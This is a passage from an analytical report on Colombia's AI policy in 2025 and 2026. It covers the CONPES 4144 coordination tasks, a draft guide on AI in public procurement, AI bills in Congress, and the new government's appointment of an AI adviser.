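The lawyers Semana interviewed in August 2026 did not expect the new government to make reform an early priority. One noted that President Abelardo de la Espriella's programme contained no specific proposal on personal data and favoured broad deregulation. Another thought other problems would take precedence.

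Without a new law, the SIC has continued to rely on circulars and individual cases. Much of its recent activity concerns identity checks. According to a Semana headline, it has told residential complexes that they cannot require biometric data for entry. In September 2026 it opened a public consultation on identity checks and personal data, which Pulzo's *SIC abre consulta pública para definir lineamientos de validación de identidad* (2026) describes as an effort to combat impersonation. The SIC will have to reconcile that effort with its aim of limiting the use of biometric data, because companies often try to stop impersonation by collecting face scans and fingerprints.

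## What was carried out, the AI bills and the change of government, 2025 to 2026

The national policy gave the government until the end of 2025 to settle how its bodies would coordinate their AI work. It is unclear how much of this they finished, and there is little sign of a formal governance model. Progress is easier to see on tasks that one body could carry out within its own field, such as purchasing rules and research funding.

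### The coordination tasks

| Task under CONPES 4144 | Lead body | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance model, fixed in a legal instrument | Dapre | 2025 | Unclear, probably unfinished |
| Guidance for public bodies that use AI | Dapre | 2025 | Unclear |
| Council of AI experts | MinCiencias | 2025 | Unclear |
| Ways to coordinate and track the policy | DNP | 2025 | General reporting system in use, but no public progress report as of August 2026 |
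| Guidance on buying AI | Colombia Compra Eficiente, the procurement agency | 2026 | Draft open for comment |
| Joint call for research projects | MinCiencias | 2026 | Call for AI and quantum projects opened in June |

The best evidence on the governance model is indirect. In November 2026 the procurement agency published a draft guide on AI in public contracting. *Así es como el gobierno utilizará la IA para facilitar las contrataciones* (Méndez Suárez, 2026) lists the rules the guide is based on: data-protection, transparency, copyright and administrative law, three Constitutional Court rulings, the SIC's 2024 circular and CONPES 4144 itself. A decree on AI governance would belong on that list, because it would set out for public bodies who coordinates AI policy. Its absence suggests that Dapre had not issued one, although the list comes from a magazine summary and may be incomplete.

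ESAP (2026), the state school of public administration, mentioned gaps in coordination in a March 2026 bulletin. This is weaker evidence because the school may have been repeating the council's diagnosis from a year earlier.

It is harder to tell whether Dapre issued its guidance for public bodies. Méndez Suárez's list also includes a "2026 guide" with no named author, which may be Dapre's. Two oversight bodies outside the executive, the Procuraduría and the Defensoría (the ombudsman's office), had already set their own rules in Joint Directive 007 of 2025. The directive set minimum standards of algorithmic transparency and required public bodies to put specific clauses in contracts for algorithmic systems. The Procuraduría can discipline officials, so they have a stronger reason to comply with the directive than they had with the voluntary ethical framework of 2021.

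DNP should have received three rounds of progress reports by now, for the periods ending in June 2025, December 2025 and June 2026. Yet in August 2026 the columnist Harold Castilla Devoz wrote in Semana's *Colombia tiene documentos sobre IA, lo que no tiene es una política* that there was no public progress report on CONPES 4144. The information is probably in DNP's SisCONPES system. Some ministries publish their own accounts, such as the sports ministry's *Informe seguimiento CONPES segundo semestre 2025*. But without a public report on the whole policy, outsiders can't tell which of the 106 actions are late or which body is delaying the others.

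DNP has been more active in bringing people together. It runs Renadia, a data analytics network meant to help public bodies share projects and avoid duplicating work. In May 2025 a DNP official opened a session on the regulatory challenges of the new policy, according to the agenda in Mesa Multiactor Inteligencia Artificial's *Retos regulatorios para la Gobernanza de la IA en Colombia* (2025). The Mesa Multiactor is a discussion group with more than 500 participants from government, the courts, companies and other sectors. Such meetings can spread good practice, but they cannot settle disputes between ministries.

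### How one action became a draft guide

The purchasing guidance was a task with a clear owner. The council saw procurement as a way to get public bodies to adopt more AI. CONPES noted that in a government survey for 2022, fewer than a quarter of 5,034 public bodies said they had used AI in digital innovation. That figure is uncertain because the bodies assessed themselves and only three of the form's 436 fields concerned AI.

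The council therefore asked Colombia Compra Eficiente to write legal guidelines for buying technology with built-in AI, with support from MinTIC and DNP. The agency began with a study of existing rules and contracts, which it announced in its July bulletin, *Boletín Edición N° 03* (2026). The study, *Diagnóstico sobre la contratación pública de soluciones tecnológicas que incorporan inteligencia artificial* (Bonilla Prieto, Saavedra Castañeda and colleagues, 2026), compared practice in the European Union, the United Kingdom and several Latin American countries. It also looked for AI components, including chatbots, machine learning and data mining, in Colombian state contracts from 2020 to 2024.

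Researchers found that Latin American countries generally have no binding rules specifically for buying AI. The European Union published model contract clauses in 2025 that set different obligations for different levels of risk, and the Colombian draft later took a similar approach.

Some of the study's figures may be unreliable. Bonilla Prieto and colleagues cite an internal MinTIC estimate that about 30% of public bodies have innovation laboratories for experimenting with AI. That is surprisingly high, even allowing for growth, given that fewer than a quarter reported using AI at all in 2022. They also write that only about 40% of public procurement by value goes through electronic platforms, but the council had used the same percentage for the share of procurement by value that belongs to the 406 bodies with training in electronic purchasing.

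The study was meant as an input to the guidelines, and the draft guide followed in late November. It goes further than the council had asked. As well as the purchase of AI systems, it covers officials' everyday use of AI in awarding and managing contracts. The main requirements are:

- permanent human supervision
- a classification of each system by how critical it is
- controls on the data that the system uses
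- a bank of model contract clauses.

Suppose a public hospital wants software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. Under the draft, the hospital would first classify the software, probably as highly critical. The hospital would need staff to supervise the rankings, controls on patient data, and suitable contract clauses.

The agency is taking comments until 10 December, according to Pulzo's *Colombia propone guía para regular el uso de inteligencia artificial*. That would leave it three weeks to finish the guide by its deadline at the end of 2026, which is tight but possible.

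Colombia Compra Eficiente could do this work without a governance model because a 2011 decree already allowed it to write procurement policy and carry out studies. Its progress supports the case for giving AI tasks to specialised bodies. But the agency had to assemble the applicable rules from several laws, courts and oversight bodies, and another agency writing guidance for schools or hospitals might have to repeat that work.

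### The 2026 call for AI research

In June 2026 MinCiencias also opened a call, ColombIA Inteligente 2026, to fund AI and quantum technology projects. According to Guevara (2026), in *Gobierno abre convocatoria para proyectos de Inteligencia Artificial*, universities, research centres and other organisations could propose solutions to environmental, social and economic problems. The call closely resembles the joint call for research projects that the council wanted by 2026, although Guevara does not connect the two.

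The size of the call is unclear, so it is hard to judge how much research it will support. Castilla Devoz describes a steep fall in MinCiencias' budget, but compares the 2025 amount with a draft 2026 budget that Congress could have changed.

MinCiencias opened the call less than two months before Petro left office, so it probably left much of the selection and payment of projects to the next government.

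### The AI bills

A law passed by Congress could settle who has authority over AI policy more firmly than any CONPES document. The Petro government tried to get one passed but ran out of time.

On 7 May 2025 MinCiencias and MinTIC filed bill 442 of 2025, less than three months after the council approved the national policy. Congress had about six weeks to debate the bill before the congressional year ended on 20 June, and shelved it. The ministries' proposal returned the next congressional year as Senate bill 043 of 2025, which Congress combined with House bill 324.

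Petro sent Congress an urgency message, which under the constitution gives a chamber 30 days to decide on a bill. According to Castilla Devoz, the combined bill was still in its first debate in May 2026. It lapsed when the congressional year ended, and its successor is bill 025 of 2026. In Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026), Adolfo Gómez of the law firm Garrigues says the new bill largely repeats the earlier text but changes some of its principles, including those on the use of local knowledge and on free competition.

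The new bill has to go through every debate from the beginning. It was before Congress in late August 2026, and it is unclear whether it has advanced since then. It will also lapse if it does not pass its first debate by 20 June 2027.

Congress has also had many narrower proposals to consider. Mesa Multiactor Inteligencia Artificial counted 28 pending AI bills when it sent Congress its views on the government's bill. Castilla Devoz writes that of ten such bills in the 2024–2025 congressional year, one passed and nine failed. Congress did pass Law 2502 of 2025, a criminal law that increases the penalty for impersonating someone with AI, but it does not change how responsibility is divided between ministries.

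Supporters presented the government's bill as a way to protect people's rights. Olaya, then science minister, called it the first in Latin America to propose ethical and democratic regulation of AI with a "sovereign vision". Díaz Malagón (2025), in *Inteligencia artificial en Colombia*, a note for senior officials, welcomed the leadership of MinCiencias and MinTIC and argued that AI systems should be open to audit and review. He did not discuss which body would audit them. This matters because MinTIC, as the authority, would have to restrain some uses of a technology that it also promotes.

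Whichever body Congress chose, the SIC would probably keep its data-protection role, because Law 1581 is a statutory law and an ordinary law cannot amend it. A new AI authority would have to share many cases with the SIC, such as one in which a hiring tool misuses applicants' data and discriminates against some of them.

Business critics have mainly warned against regulating too early. At an event organised by DNP and the Universidad Externado in November 2025, Jaime Rincón of the banking association Asobancaria argued for waiting to see how the technology develops before setting rigid rules. According to *¿Impulsando el uso de IA en Colombia?* (Morales Torres, 2025), he feared that hurried rules would burden banks, retailers and outsourcing companies, which he said already had strong data governance. The lawyer Lorenzo Villegas-Carrasquilla, quoted in Semana, also thought the bill could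 harm the sector, and expected the new government not to support it as it stood.

Rincón's argument is reasonable for banks, which already have a specialised supervisor, but less convincing for industries without one. Waiting also has drawbacks. At the same event, a researcher from the polling firm Centro Nacional de Consultoría reported that the share of Colombians using generative AI had risen from 9.6% in 2023 to about one in four in 2025. Castilla Devoz makes a similar point about schools, where students and teachers use AI without training or binding guidance from the education ministry.

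### The De la Espriella government

President Abelardo de la Espriella took office in August 2026 and promised in his inaugural speech to prioritize education in AI, programming, data science and robotics. Castilla Devoz agreed with the aim but noted that the speech contained no target or budget for it.

On 18 September the new president made his most important appointment on AI so far, naming David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, as his chief unpaid adviser on AI. Murcia (2026) reported the appointment that day in *David Vélez será asesor ad honorem del Gobierno para impulsar la IA*. The announcement followed a meeting of more than three hours in Barranquilla. According to Radio Santa Fe's *De La Espriella proyecta convertir a Colombia en el primer país* (2026), the president asked Vélez to help make the state smaller and more efficient, change education, and use technology to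 direct social programmes to the people who need them.

Vélez and his team are to present a project that the government would turn into a "policy of state", meaning one intended to outlast a single government. Colombia already has a national AI policy, CONPES 4144, which runs to 2030, but the president did not mention it in the remarks Radio Santa Fe reported. Vélez could propose a way to carry it out or a replacement for it.

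Vélez's legal standing is also unclear. Being an unpaid adviser does not by itself give him power to issue rules, spend public money or instruct ministers. His influence will depend on his access to the president, much as the advisory office's did under Duque. Unlike most officials, he has run a large technology company, Nubank. But Nubank does business in Colombia, and rules on credit scoring or personal data would affect it directly. The government would need to manage that conflict of interest, especially if Vélez's team helps to write such rules.

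MinTIC has described a larger role for itself. On 25 September the new ICT minister, Alexandra Falla Zerrate, called for faster development of the country's technological capacity and said technology should be part of economic policy as a whole. In Grupo de Diarios América's *MinTIC pide acelerar adopción de la IA* (2026), republished from El Tiempo, she compares the ministry to an "operating system" that connects the government's technology programmes. Under CONPES 4144, however, Dapre is responsible for designing how AI policy is coordinated. Vélez is also supposed to lead the AI effort, so the new government has added another possible coordinator without clearly replacing the old one.

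CONPES 4144 remains formally in force, since a change of president does not cancel it. The procurement agency was still using it in November. That month, El Espectador's *Gobierno busca integrar la IA a la contratación estatal* (2026) presented the draft guide as an initiative of the new government. De la Espriella now chairs the council and appoints the ministers who vote in it, so he could replace the policy fairly easily, or leave it in place and let ministries give its actions low priority in their budgets.

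It is unclear whether the president's wish for a smaller state will affect MinCiencias or MinTIC. Merging or abolishing a ministry would require authority from Congress, but a budget cut could weaken one much sooner. MinCiencias is probably more exposed, because it works mainly through grants.

The next chance to settle these roles is the national development plan, the law that sets each government's priorities and investments for its four-year term. DNP prepares the plan, and the constitution requires the government to send it to Congress within six months of taking office, by early February 2027. It is unclear what the plan will include on AI. Because it is a law, it could give one body a firmer coordinating role than CONPES 4144 did, without waiting for a separate AI bill.
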